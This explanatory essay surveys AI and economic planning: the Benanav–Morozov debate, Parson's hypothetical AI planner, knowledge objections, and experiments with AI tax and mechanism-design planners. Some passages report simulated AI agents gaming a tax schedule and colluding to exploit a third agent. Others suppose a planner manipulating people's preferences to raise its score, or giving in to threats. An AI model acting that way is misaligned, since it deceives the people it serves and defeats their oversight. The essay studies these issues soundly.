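If the AI program is estimated to cost 20 million, the board funds it and the workshops have to wait. If the estimate rises to 30 million, the program no longer fits the budget and the workshops get the money, although no member has changed their mind about either. A real board would probably bargain over a smaller version, but the firm that wants to build the program still has a reason to estimate 20 million. If the program then costs 30 million, next year's board must find another 10 million or abandon a half-finished system.

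### Can people vote on a tool that will change them?

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, objects that people don't have settled values to bring to such a vote. In his essay *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, he accuses socialists of treating technology as neutral equipment that a better government can use for better goals. He argues that people discover what AI is for by using it, and that their values change in the process.

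In the school example, the board might judge the program by its fairness, privacy and energy use. After using it for a year, teachers may have changed their minds about what counts as cheating, and pupils about what it means to write an essay. Morozov concludes that "there is no stable vantage point from which to govern". He imagines a board that requires AI to be fair, protect privacy and support well-being, and users who still feel that someone designed it without consulting them.

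Morozov wants many experiments instead, backed by real resources. A city might run open models trained on public documents and local knowledge, under rules its residents set. Artists and archivists might build models for endangered languages. People would live with these systems for a while and then change or abandon them.

Benanav replied that AI is not the only thing that changes what people want. Having a child or moving to another country does too, and people still have to decide whether to do it. He also said that boards do not need settled values, because they choose between rival projects. One group wants the AI program and another wants the workshops, and each has its own picture of a good school. In his view, society works out what it values by funding one project, seeing what happens and voting again. Morozov's city models would need computing power and skilled staff, so someone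 would have to decide which ones to fund.

This is a good answer to the claim that people can't choose without settled values, and the design lets schools try the tools before anyone asks for 30 million points. But by the next vote, the program has already changed the people voting. If pupils have come to depend on it, they may vote to extend it whether or not it taught them well. The board could leave some schools without the program for a few years, so that some teachers and pupils could judge it without having used it.

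Morozov, in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, answered that values in Benanav's design move almost entirely in one direction. They begin in the Free Sector, which consists of clubs, churches, parties and arts groups that rely on volunteers. Citizens support these groups from equal budgets of points that they can only give away. The boards then apply the values to firms, and Morozov finds no way for production to change the values in return. He overstates this, since workers in Benanav's firms propose investments based on what they notice at work. Morozov would call that learning facts, but learning facts is hard to separate from forming values. A teacher who finds that pupils ask the program questions they were ashamed to ask in class has learned a fact, and may also start to value something new.

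Morozov also argues that trade-offs are not fixed, because people sometimes find a third option that makes the choice unnecessary. For example, a free model that runs on a school's old computers might leave enough money for the workshops. But nobody can count on finding such an option, and Morozov does not say how to divide the 100 million points. He admits that Benanav wants blueprints and that he has "handed him a mood board".

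Morozov's complaint about motivation is harder to dismiss. He suspects most people would rather colonize Mars than attend endless meetings about a shrinking pie, and he sees nothing in the boards that anyone would fight for. *Beyond capitalism* (Benanav, May 2026) sets out a transition through a sequence of reforms, each meant to shift power and make the next one possible. This partly explains how to reach such an economy, but does less to explain why people would want to.

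### What a fixed budget brings back

Morozov's sharpest criticism is that Benanav's accounting rules bring back the pressure to be efficient. Firms must balance their points, and a firm that repeatedly fails to do so goes into receivership and loses control over its production. So a firm must count the cost of everything it does, including caring for its workers.

Suppose the bakery's workers slow down the line to make the job less exhausting, and the chain's share of shoppers' spending falls by a tenth. Next quarter it gets 18 million points instead of 20 million and can hire fewer people. The chain is therefore under pressure to sell, but less than a capitalist firm, because workers who leave keep their pay from their association and the chain doesn't need a surplus to invest. Its budget limits what it can do but doesn't require it to sell as much as possible. Morozov mocks the idea of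 pursuing care efficiently, but a hospital that wastes its nurses' time gives less care.

Choosing between plans also brings back something like a price. A city that gives up 3 hectares of park for 300 flats under plan A values a hectare at no more than 100 flats, even if nobody says so. Suppose a second city gives up 600 flats to get 3 hectares. If each had made the opposite choice, the two together would have had the same area of park and 300 more flats. Planners use shadow prices to avoid this kind of loss. Benanav expects the boards' decisions to be somewhat incoherent and calls this a virtue, because the economy can keep moving while people disagree. Losing the 300 flats may be justified if the two cities really want different things, but it is harder to defend if the difference depends on who turned up to vote.

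Morozov also quotes the economists James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg, who wrote in 1991 that the market economy "neither maximizes nor minimizes anything". If they are right, capitalism as a whole has no single criterion either, although each firm pursues profit. Benanav can answer that investors compare nearly all projects by expected return, and that their choices shape what everyone else can do later.

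Planning without a single objective has two advantages. Board members can object to problems that nobody had thought to measure, such as noise, and firms have no single score to inflate.

But a score can help outsiders show that a decision was bad. With many criteria, nearly every project is the best at something, and a board can defend a steelworks in a member's home town by pointing to jobs, resilience or local pride. The board can reject a proposal on technical grounds only if another is better on every criterion, which becomes rare as criteria are added. If a separate coin toss decided which of two proposals was better on each criterion, one proposal would win on every criterion half the time with two criteria, and one time in 512 with ten.

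### How to mislead a board

Benanav expects vested interests to survive but to have less to gain, since nobody can grow rich from an investment and all citizens have the same number of points to give to political groups. Firms keep their accounts open to inspection. Evaluation Committees of workers from similar firms, users, experts and neighbours check the results and publicize failures. Committee members are drawn by lot, which makes it harder for a firm to win them over in advance.

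These are sensible protections against money, but they do less about the interests that board members bring with them. Teachers on the education board know a great deal about schools, but they might vote against a program that would replace some of them, even if it helped pupils. Benanav considers two remedies: a general election in which parties compete for seats on all the boards, and a second chamber that can send plans back. Either would weaken the teachers' influence, though most of the new members would know less about schools.

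Benanav also expects firms with a record of successful innovation to get money more easily. This is reasonable, but reputation could then give successful firms some of the advantage that retained profit gives them now. Firms that succeeded early would get more projects, which would give them more chances to succeed and leave less money for newcomers.

The operating budgets depend on sales or on the number of pupils, so a firm can't get an easier target by hiding what it can produce, as Soviet firms could, although it might still hide spare capacity from its Evaluation Committee. The investment budgets give a firm that needs votes a reason to promise too much. The board's staff can check a cost estimate much more easily than a promise that pupils will be happier.

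The Data Matrix has no power to decide, but it could still have great influence. Benanav imagines an interface like ChatGPT that turns its statistics into stories and charts. A member with 200 proposals to read will rely on the summary, so a forecast that leaves out teachers' workload could change the vote. In a reply to both men, also published in The Ideas Letter, the literary scholar Leif Weatherby argues that AI is the decision-making logic of capitalism in material form. This is too sweeping, but forecasting programs do usually have a single objective, a low average error, and they can reach it while doing badly on rare events and small groups.

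Benanav would let anyone petition to change or add an indicator. Care workers, for instance, could ask for interviews in place of time-and-motion studies. Petitions would help when an indicator is missing, but less when the fault is in a model that few people understand. Several groups with rival models would be more likely to find that fault.

In the same reply to Morozov, Benanav wrote that AI agents, which are meant to plan and carry out complex tasks by themselves, "remain undelivered". This is no longer true. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Morozov's answer already mentioned Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes working programs from ordinary instructions.

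Benanav prefers green energy to AI partly because of that claim and partly because of how much energy AI uses. His case for the boards doesn't depend on the claim. If AI were useless, no school district would ask for 30 million points to build a program. The better AI works, the more sectors will want it, and the more carefully society will have to divide the electricity and skilled labour it needs.

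Working agents do cause a practical problem for the boards. Benanav wants to reward firms for preparing proposals because the preparation takes so much work, but an agent could do much of it cheaply. A board might then receive thousands of well-written proposals and need other agents to sort them, and its members would vote only on the proposals those agents selected.

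## Proposals for an AI planner and the knowledge objection

In Benanav's economy, elected boards make the decisions with advice from computers. Edward Parson, who teaches environmental law in Los Angeles, considers an AI with much more authority in *Max* (2020). He imagines a program called Max that directs a whole economy, and assumes it can do any well-specified calculation, however much computing it requires. This assumption sets aside the dispute over computing time, but leaves open what information Max needs, what its goals should be and who controls it.

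### Three versions of Max

People in Max's economy still choose what to buy. Goods are still scarce, so they have prices and shoppers have budgets. Many people still work, mostly in firms, and Parson compares three ways Max could direct those firms.

"Quantity Max" sends each firm its inputs and an output quota, as Gosplan did, but without arithmetic errors. Parson rejects this version because, although the deliveries would all match, managers would still have information about their factories that Max lacked. They could use it to cut quality, skim off materials or mistreat workers. The Soviet officials who counted inedible meat toward their target could have done the same under Max.

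"Price Max" sets every price and lets firms decide what to do and keep enough of their profit to make the effort worthwhile, so managers gain by finding a cheaper input or a better process. This is close to Lange's planning board without the trial and error. But Max would need all the facts that market prices reflect, and with them it would mostly arrive at the prices the market would have produced.

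Parson therefore prefers "Pigovian Max", named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing the harm that producers do to others. Buyers and sellers agree on a price, and Max then applies a tax or subsidy. Suppose two workshops each sell a table for $50. One lets varnish run into a river, doing $12 of damage per table. The other trains apprentices, which is worth $5 per table to the firms that later hire them. With Max's adjustments, the first table costs $62 and the second $45. Buyers see the adjustment before they commit, and don't need to know the reason for it. Max would also take away the extra profit that firms earn only because they lack competitors.

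This version concedes a great deal to Hayek. Even with unlimited computing power, Parson leaves most production decisions to the market, and he says Max now looks more like a comprehensive regulator than a replacement for the market. Max still needs figures for things without a market price, such as a clean river. The prices it starts from are also not fully reliable, because people may bargain less carefully, or dishonestly, if they know the prices will be adjusted. Parson admits that Max might have to check some of those prices by calculating them itself.

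### Four numbers for the voters

Max could correct for pollution without a full theory of what is good for society, but it would need an objective function to decide how to divide the gain from each sale. If a buyer would pay up to $80 for a table and the workshop would accept as little as $40, any price in between suits both. Max could charge poor buyers less, pay poor sellers more, or take part of the $40 difference as tax without preventing the sale.

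Parson's objective adds up everyone's welfare, using four numbers that people would set democratically: how much extra weight the worst-off receive, how much less the future counts than the present, how strongly to avoid risk, and how much consumption counts relative to things like a healthy environment. A legislature could write the numbers into law, parties could campaign on them, or a jury of citizens drawn by lot could choose them.

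Small changes in these numbers could have large effects. Suppose a product will do $100 of damage in 50 years. If Max discounts the future at 1 percent a year, the damage adds $61 to the price today, compared with $9 at 5 percent.

Parson doesn't give a formula for weighing inequality, but a common one divides the value of an extra dollar by the recipient's income raised to some power. If the power is zero, a dollar counts the same for everyone. If it is one, a dollar for a person with $20,000 counts four times as much as a dollar for a person with $80,000. Max would then approve a price change that costs the richer person $3 and gives the poorer one $1, but it would reject the same change if the power were zero.

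Voters can debate four numbers much more easily than a plan for a million products, but setting the price of a table from those numbers also requires many technical estimates. Parson thinks the biggest danger is capture, because anyone who could influence Max's decisions even slightly would have unprecedented power, and the program's apparent neutrality might hide it. If varnish makers persuaded the technicians that the pollution damage was $10 per table instead of $12, buyers of ten million tables would pay $20 million less for polluting the river, without any change to the four numbers. Parson recommends transparency and a way for people to challenge decisions that harm them, but admits that at this level of generality he can offer little more than calls for vigilance.

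Setting prices individually for each person would add to the danger. Max could tax firms that make their workers miserable, which most people might welcome. It could also charge more to people who are grumpy or belong to an unpopular religion, and Parson warns that it would be easy to move from one to the other by accident. The separate adjustment gives some protection, since neighbours could compare what Max had added to the price of the same purchase.

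Max also has to measure each person's welfare, and purchases are an imperfect guide because people buy cigarettes and save too little for old age. Parson suggests giving everyone a personal AI assistant, "Mini-Max", that learns what its owner wants by observing and asking. It would pass on only the information Max needs and keep the rest private.

This is better than sending everything to the planner, but a loyal assistant would have reason to exaggerate how much airport noise bothers its owner. If all the assistants did this, Max's figures would overstate suffering, much as Soviet reports understated capacity. Parson notes that the assistant's loyalty to its owner could conflict with Max's pursuit of the social optimum, but leaves the problem for other work.

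### Flour or bread

Samothrakis describes planning in terms of reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. The program starts in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. It searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward over time. In an economy, an action might be inventing and making a product, and the reward might be money or a measure of the product's usefulness.

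For a fixed policy, the long-run value of each state follows from

V = R + PV

Here V lists the values of the states, R lists the immediate rewards, and P gives the chance of moving from each state to each other state. Later rewards count for less. The equation has the same form as the planners' equation, x = Ax + d. Since an input-output table lists only known products, Samothrakis concludes that solving the planners' equation isn't planning in the strict sense. Planners who relied on a table from 2023 would have "a perfect 2023 economy" by 2030. To do better, they would have to search for new products.

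A search needs a reward to guide it, so Goodhart's law applies again. Samothrakis therefore wants planners to model as little of the economy as possible and let the people who use a product judge its quality. He also wants them to favour goods that will be useful whatever people turn out to want.

He defines such goods using a formula for power from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues on why AI systems might seek power. The formula measures how useful a situation is across many possible goals. For each goal, it takes the best total reward obtainable from that situation and subtracts the reward for being there at the start. It then averages the results over all the goals and rescales the average to an amount per period.

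In a simplified example with one future period, a household will want bread, pancakes, noodles, pizza or cake next week, each with the same probability. The household can make any of these from a bag of flour, but that takes some work, so the flour is worth 6 points in every case. A loaf is worth 10 points if the household wants bread and nothing otherwise. The flour averages 6 points and the loaf 2, so flour gives the household more power. But if the chance of wanting bread were 70 percent, the loaf would average 7 points and be the better choice. Planners no longer have to plan for a single goal, but they still have to decide which goals to include and how likely each one is.

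Samothrakis would have planners supply tools, processed materials, raw coffee beans, compatible batteries and instruction videos, and leave much of the finishing to homes and local cooperatives. Planners would have to guess less about people's tastes, but households would have more work to do. People tired from their jobs may prefer bread to flour, and complex equipment such as hospital scanners can't be assembled at home. However, his planning institution would run alongside the market and deliver basic goods such as shoes and soap directly.

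The institution would have five branches with partly conflicting duties. One looks for new products, one protects the supply of basic goods, one calculates production, one can veto unfair or harmful products, and one checks how the others measure success. The last branch should notice when meeting a target proves very little, for example when a board plans 100 houses a year knowing it could build far more. No one would work there permanently. Staff would come on loan for five to seven years, and many citizens would join by lot. Having one branch look for new measures is a sensible response to Goodhart's law because changing measures are harder to game, but they also make it harder to compare one year with the next.

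### Who should own the oven?

Samothrakis wrote in 2023 that machine learning had failed to capture tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words. His main example was self-driving cars, which seemed out of reach without something close to human intelligence. Driverless taxis now operate commercially. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI increasingly turns tacit knowledge into data that a company can copy and send to headquarters.

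They use a model with a headquarters and two local managers, who could be running cafés. If only the manager can know what the neighbourhood likes, it is better for her to own the oven. She could then earn something even if she fell out with headquarters, so she has more reason to learn her customers' tastes. If software can learn those tastes from sales data, headquarters can own both the oven and the knowledge. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

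λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is how many times more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α is the share of the ordinary yield that the manager could get without headquarters. If α is 0.2, the formula guarantees that central ownership is better only when coordination raises the yield by more than 60 percent. Central ownership can still be better when the gain is smaller.

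Headquarters may also have too many cafés to keep track of. With N cafés, of which it can follow K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and the same α, λ must exceed about 6 if headquarters can follow 20 of them, but only about 1.2 if it can follow all 100. AI can increase K because it reads and compares far more information than a human manager.

Companies were moving in this direction long before modern AI. In the 1980s a program at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. This fits the model, but big chains also have other advantages, such as bargaining power over suppliers.

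More direct evidence that AI can pass on tacit skills comes from a study by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of customer service agents who received an AI assistant. According to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*, agents who got the tool in their fifth month were solving about 3.2 problems an hour by their tenth, compared with 2.6 for agents who never had it. The tool was trained on records of earlier conversations, so those records must have contained some of what skilled agents knew, including things they might have struggled to explain.

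In that study, however, the knowledge went to the workers. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that headquarters also has tacit knowledge, for instance about marketing and supply chains. A café owner who can get this knowledge from an AI may no longer need to belong to a chain. Goldfarb expects access to AI to spread quickly, which would help independent owners as well as headquarters.

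He also doubts that a model of a firm supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism. One reason to agree with him is that the model takes the value of output as given. A café chain learns that value by selling coffee at market prices, but Mises's planner has no market price for a railway, and moving knowledge to headquarters doesn't create one.

### Knowledge nobody has written down

Followers of Hayek and Mises often combine three claims about why planners lack the knowledge they need: that planners can't collect the data, that some of the data don't exist yet, and that people's preferences change as the plan takes effect. Better AI weakens the first claim most.

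The Cosmos Institute describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She responds to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and their earlier meetings, but couldn't list these cues. A program could learn from recordings, but someone has to decide what to record and what counts as a sign of trustworthiness. The economist Lynne Kiesling, who writes Knowledge Problem, similarly argues that knowledge involves perception and judgment, and that data are an incomplete substitute for it.

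Driving used to be a standard example of a skill that nobody could write down. The Cosmos Institute concedes that machines have learned it, but argues that driving is mainly about seeing and moving, and that AI still falters in games of complicated social reasoning. The claim about games has been doubtful since 2022, when Meta's program Cicero placed in the top tenth of players in an online league of Diplomacy, a game of negotiation and betrayal. Now that AI agents can finish day-long tasks, the fact that a job requires judgment is no longer a good reason to assume that a machine can't do it.

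A bank could test whether a machine can learn what a manager knows by having the manager and a program predict which loans will fail. The manager might do better with borrowers she has known for twenty years, but an advantage in some cases would not prove that no machine can learn what she knows.

Dishonesty is a separate problem from data collection. A sensor can record how fast a machine runs, but a manager may still conceal that it could run faster. Parson assumes that sensors, rewards for honest disclosure and penalties for lying would keep dishonesty manageable, but admits that this assumption is contestable. AI would help both inspectors looking for inconsistent figures and managers trying to make false figures consistent.

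### Knowledge that doesn't exist yet

Some knowledge doesn't exist yet, because nobody can know whether a new product will sell until someone offers it. Sony's surveys missed the demand for the Walkman partly because no similar product existed. The Cosmos Institute adds a story from the economist Israel Kirzner about a mother who pays $5 for a toy that calms her teething child, then sees that it is only some marbles in a clear plastic container. She had all the facts she needed to make one in her kitchen for less than a dollar, but hadn't noticed the opportunity.

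AI is already weakening the part of this argument about ideas, since a program can go through millions of combinations such as marbles and a container. Megger cites the philosopher Emanuele Martinelli, who argued in 2024 that AI can pursue goals but can't generate new ones the way entrepreneurs do. This is hard to maintain now that AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, which requires them to set many intermediate goals for themselves. They may not choose their own ultimate goals, but the public is unlikely to want a planner that does.

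Even a good idea has to be tried on real customers, and a planner can do that too. Parson suggests that Max, the AI planner, could propose new products to firms, give them slightly favourable prices and watch what happens. The example of the Walkman therefore does not refute Cockshott and Cottrell, who wanted experiments without capitalists.

The stronger version of the argument is about personal risk. A survey respondent gives up nothing, while a buyer gives up money and an investor may lose a fortune. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, whom Kiesling quotes, argue that without profit and loss there is no economically meaningful way to separate projects worth doing from those that are merely possible. Megger's point about entrepreneurs who risk their own property also still holds with better computers, since even perfect forecasts would not replace their incentives.

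People are more careful when they risk their own money, and those who keep making bad bets lose it. More computing power has neither effect. A planner could imitate the second by dividing the investment budget among several AI programs and giving more to those whose projects did well, but someone would have to judge the projects. Sales could show whether an investment in kettles had done well, but it may take decades to learn whether a railway was worth building. In a capital market, investors trade on their differing views of a railway long before its results are known, and the share price reflects those trades.

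The objection therefore remains strong for large, long-lived investments and is weaker for consumer goods. Real markets also provide less of this discipline than the argument assumes, because fund managers and executives mostly risk other people's money.

### Preferences that change with the plan

Samothrakis repeats the film-maker Adam Curtis's story about Soviet planners whose computers predicted that people wanted stacked heels. By the time the planners had told the factories how many to make, stacked heels had gone out of fashion. A faster planner might have avoided this mistake. Preferences that the plan itself creates are harder to deal with. The economist James Buchanan, whom Megger quotes, thought people don't have well-defined objectives "that exist independently of choices themselves".

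Megger also cites an argument that nobody inside a complex system can accurately predict it, because acting on the system changes it. This is too strong, because a forecast can be accurate even if everybody reacts to it. Suppose a cinema publishes a forecast of tonight's audience, and people avoid crowds, so that attendance is always 160 minus the forecast. A forecast of 90 brings 70 people, but a forecast of 80 brings 80. An AI planner could find such a forecast.

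However, an accurate forecast doesn't help the planner choose if several plans would each make people want what they get. Suppose a town can spend its leisure budget on video games or on music lessons. After a year of either, people would have come to enjoy it and would rate the plan 8 out of 10. The planner could predict both ratings correctly and still have no reason in the data to prefer one plan.

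Better AI weakens this claim least, and may strengthen it. A program that predicts well what changes people's minds can raise its satisfaction score by leading them to want whatever is cheapest to supply. Advertisers already try to do this, so the objection applies to markets as well. But advertisers compete with each other, and their sales figures don't have to serve as the measure of how well society is doing, as Max's objective would.

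Kiesling quotes the economist Stephen Phelan's remark that humans have to tell an AI what to care about. Even an AI that predicted perfectly would need someone to say which changes in people count as improvements. Parson wants each personal assistant to represent its owner's considered interests, undistorted by habit or by other people's manipulation. Keeping the assistants separate from Max, the program that sets the prices, would help because Max wouldn't also report how satisfied people were. But this would work only if someone other than the planner built and checked the assistants.

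## Experiments in which AI systems set economic policy

Parson's Max was hypothetical, but since 2020 researchers have built small AI planners and let them set taxes, divide money or direct production. Most worked in simulated economies, and a few also set the rules for real people playing for money.

### A tax that maximizes equality times productivity

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a computer game in which four simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Each house earns its builder between 11 and 22 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Each worker is a neural network that learns by trial and error to earn as many coins as it can with little effort. Without taxes, the two least skilled workers learned to gather materials and sell them to the most skilled, who did most of the building.

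Another network, the planner, sets tax rates for seven income brackets ten times per game, and the game divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner sees their incomes but not their skill or effort. It learns while they adapt to its taxes, and it tries to maximize

equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything.

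The researchers chose this objective, and it treats the richest worker in a surprising way. With four workers, the formula works out to

2 × poorest + 4/3 × second poorest + 2/3 × second richest + 0 × richest

Suppose the workers have 10, 10, 20 and 40 coins. Equality is about 0.58 and the total is 80, so the score is 46.7. If the richest worker earns and keeps another 10 coins, the total rises to 90 but equality falls to about 0.52, so the score stays at 46.7. That worker's extra earnings raise the score only if some of the money reaches the others through taxes or trade. The objective also leaves out effort, so an exhausted worker with 20 coins counts the same as a rested one.

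The AI planner scored 16 percent higher than a tax schedule based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets rates according to the spread of incomes and how strongly people's earnings respond to taxes. Equality was 47 percent higher and productivity 11 percent lower than with no taxes. The comparison with Saez somewhat favors the AI planner, because his formula is designed for a different measure of welfare and a single tax period. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a later version scored 12 percent higher than the Saez schedule on equality times productivity, but the learned taxes only matched the schedule in a one-period economy where his formula gives the exact optimum.

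The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in one period and little in the next, which works when the tax rate is lower on higher incomes. Suppose the tax is 60 percent on the first 100 coins and 20 percent on the rest. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 120 in tax, but one who earns 200 in the first period and nothing in the second pays 80. The planner still did well, since it had trained with workers who used the trick. But the workers could only use tricks that the game allowed, so they couldn't hide a house or take unrecorded wood as payment.

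Zheng and colleagues also tested one of the learned tax schedules on Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The players earned real money and were told not to communicate. They couldn't trade, because none of the trading screens was usable enough. The AI's schedule did about as well as Saez's on equality times productivity, and better on a measure that gave more weight to poorer players. Some people blocked others from reaching the wood and stone, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. The researchers said they did not endorse the schedule for a real economy.

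### Rules that win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used players' votes as the objective. In their game, one player receives 10 coins each round and three others usually receive fewer, in some games only 2 each. All four decide how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 percent before a rule divides it among them. If the rich player puts in 5 coins and the others each put in the only 2 they have, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

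| Rule for dividing the fund | Rich player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Equal shares reward people who contribute nothing, and the second rule preserves the inequality the players started with. The third rule rewards sacrifice, but here the rich player puts in 5 coins and gets back 2.5, so they have little reason to contribute.

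The researchers trained neural networks to imitate earlier human players, then trained an AI system to find the rule that would win the most votes from these imitations. The resulting rule was close to the third rule, but paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. New players then tried two rules and voted on which to play again. The AI's rule won 66.2 percent of the votes against equal shares, 60.8 percent against the second rule and 54.5 percent against the third. In the most unequal games it won only 47.4 percent against the third rule, which was statistically a tie. It also won 62.4 percent against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote.

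When all four players started with the same amount, the AI beat the second rule by rewarding contributions even more generously. *Deep mechanism design* suggests that this helped players learn sooner that contributing is profitable.

These votes were more informative than Beer's satisfaction dials would have been, because the players had experienced both rules and were answering a specific question. They also had no reason to misreport their preference, since a rule's chance of being used again equalled its share of the votes.

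The voters were crowdworkers in Britain and the United States, and they chose between rules in a game the researchers had designed. Three poorer players can also outvote one rich player. Koster and colleagues acknowledged this danger, a "tyranny of the majority", and suggested building protections for minorities into the objective.

In this game the rich player had some protection anyway, because the others needed that player's contributions. A minority whose contributions nobody needed would not have had this protection. The researchers trained a second system with simulated players who maximized their own winnings, and in unequal games it learned to give most of the fund to the three poorer players. When real people played under that rule, the rich player soon stopped contributing and the group earned less. Across all the games, 57.2 percent preferred the first system's rule.

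In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) measured the planner's success in a later game by the total coins players took home instead of by votes. The planner hands out coins from a pool of 200, and four players decide how many to keep and how many to return. Returned coins grow by 40 percent. When the planner gave everyone equal shares, people kept too much and the pool usually ran dry. When it gave out coins in proportion to what each player had last returned, anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on.

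The AI system also excluded players who failed to return coins, but it soon let them back in. People took home about 150 percent more than under the best of the simple rules, and the coins were more evenly spread than under the proportional rule. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated the AI's policy. It worked equally well and players liked it better, though an objective based only on coins does not measure that preference.

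### Language models as taxpayers and planners

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to simulate both the public and the government. A hundred copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model made by Meta, play American workers with incomes based on census data. One plays a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. Each worker chooses how many hours to work, and another copy, the planner, changes the tax rates once a simulated year. The planner reads a record of its best earlier attempts and tries to improve on them without being retrained.

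The objective divides each worker's welfare by their pre-tax income and adds up the results, so poorer workers count for more. Unlike the AI Economist's main objective, it includes effort. It also includes a large penalty if a worker is dissatisfied with the taxes, set so that a rate one bracket out of line halves that worker's welfare. The planner can therefore raise its score by choosing taxes that satisfy a language model's simulation of an entrepreneur.

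The planner's taxes scored 93 percent higher than actual American taxes. A gain that large from changing tax rates alone probably comes more from the dissatisfaction penalty than from any fault in American taxes. The abstract also reports an improvement over Saez's method, but in the main comparison the researchers' version of that method, which searched for better rates by trial, outscored the planner, at 114 percent above the American taxes. Karten and colleagues list further limits, including fixed skills, a single small model and no trade.

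The workers could also elect the planner. In a run with three workers, two kept electing each other and exploiting the third without being programmed to do so. The third ended up about 25 percent worse off.

*TaxAgent* (2025) describes another language-model planner, which made a simulated economy more equal without a large loss of productivity.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested whether language models make good planners without being trained for the job. They asked 20 models to distribute tasks among 12 smaller models. The score multiplied equality in the number of tasks by correct answers per unit of cost, much like the AI Economist's objective. The best model scored 30.13, while a simple rule that gave each task to whichever model had received the fewest scored 36.46. Random assignment scored 27.63, higher than 15 of the 20 models.

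Most of the models gave too much of the work to the most able recipients. They shared it more evenly when the instructions included threats or temptations. But a planner that gives in to threats could also be pushed to favour a few people, so this is not necessarily an improvement. Newer models have overtaken the ones in this test, so the ranking is out of date. The score also counts more work as more welfare, which many workers would dispute.

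A planner trained on simulated people can go wrong if they don't behave like real ones. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, had 100 language-model agents live in a simulated version of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal. No AI set policy there. With 12 times as many tourists arriving, business revenue was 4.6 times higher, but wages hardly differed, and the agents changed the price of only about 0.3 percent of menu items. Agents given a cash grant spent 3 to 4 percent of it, while human households typically spend 20 to 50 percent of a windfall. A planner trained in this town would learn that cash grants do almost nothing for local shops.

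Using a different language model changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues measured. The results also depended on how long the simulation ran. After two weeks, the agents' wealth ranking was nearly the same as at the start, which suggests a society where the poor stay poor. In the one run that lasted 26 weeks, the ranking changed considerably more.

Other simulations look more realistic. In *SimCity* (2025), language models play households, firms, a central bank and a government, and the results match a checklist of known economic patterns. This is weak evidence that the models behave like people, since their training data may have included textbooks describing those patterns. The developers warn that they have not calibrated the simulation with real data and that it does not predict reality.

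### A planner that beat a simulated market

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) examines a program that compares a planner with a market. The program generates artificial economies with 150 sectors and runs both systems in each. The planner follows fixed rules and doesn't learn. It estimates demand with an average error of about 3 percent, uses a production table to calculate how much each sector must make, and gives priority to essential goods. In the market, 140 firms respond to changing prices over ten rounds.

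A separate part of the program adds up eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption and rights violations. It repeats the calculation with 25 random sets of weights, so the result doesn't depend on one person's view of what matters most. The planner's mean loss was 0.1018, compared with 0.3072 for the market and 0.2679 for a second market with steadier prices and more reserves. The planner also had the lowest loss in 100 further economies.

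Fernández Salguero nevertheless denies that this proves planning superior, because all these economies give the planner the same built-in advantages. One is the production table, which the planner uses to work out how much steel the tractor factories will need. The firms don't use the table and can make tractors without buying steel. This makes production easier for them, but a tractor maker's orders never lead the steel mills to produce more.

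Many sectors also have no firms. The program assigns each firm to a sector at random, so the expected number of empty sectors is

150 × (149/150)¹⁴⁰ ≈ 59

In a representative economy, 61 of the 150 sectors (40.7 percent) had no firm. New firms could not enter these sectors however high prices rose, whereas in a real economy the unmet demand would give people a reason to start them. In a simulated fuel crisis, 78 percent of the demand for essential goods went unmet under the market, compared with 8 percent under the planner, but the missing firms probably account for much of this gap.

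The program also sets the planner's rights violations to zero, whatever the planner does. A real planning office might force people to work or take their property without a hearing, but neither could lower this planner's score. So the program's search for conditions under which the planner does badly can't find a rights violation.

The program can also miss shortages, because it compares everything a sector makes with what final users want, without subtracting what other industries use. In the earlier example of coal and steel, the mills use 50 units of coal and final users want another 50. If the mines produced only 60, final users would get 10, but the program would compare 60 with 50 and record no shortage.

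Fernández Salguero concludes that "the planner dominates the encoded alternatives, but the encoding contains persistent advantages". A fair comparison would have to use the same production table for both institutions, let firms enter empty sectors, and make rights violations depend on what each system did.

### When people can lie, organize or leave

The best evidence that a planner can train on simulated people and then work with real ones comes from the common-pool game. Koster and colleagues found that their imitations of human players closely predicted how much new players would earn, how equal their earnings would be, and how long the pool would last. But those players decided only how many coins to return. The *Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes a similar point about the AI Economist, whose advantage over Saez depends on people responding only in ways the game includes.

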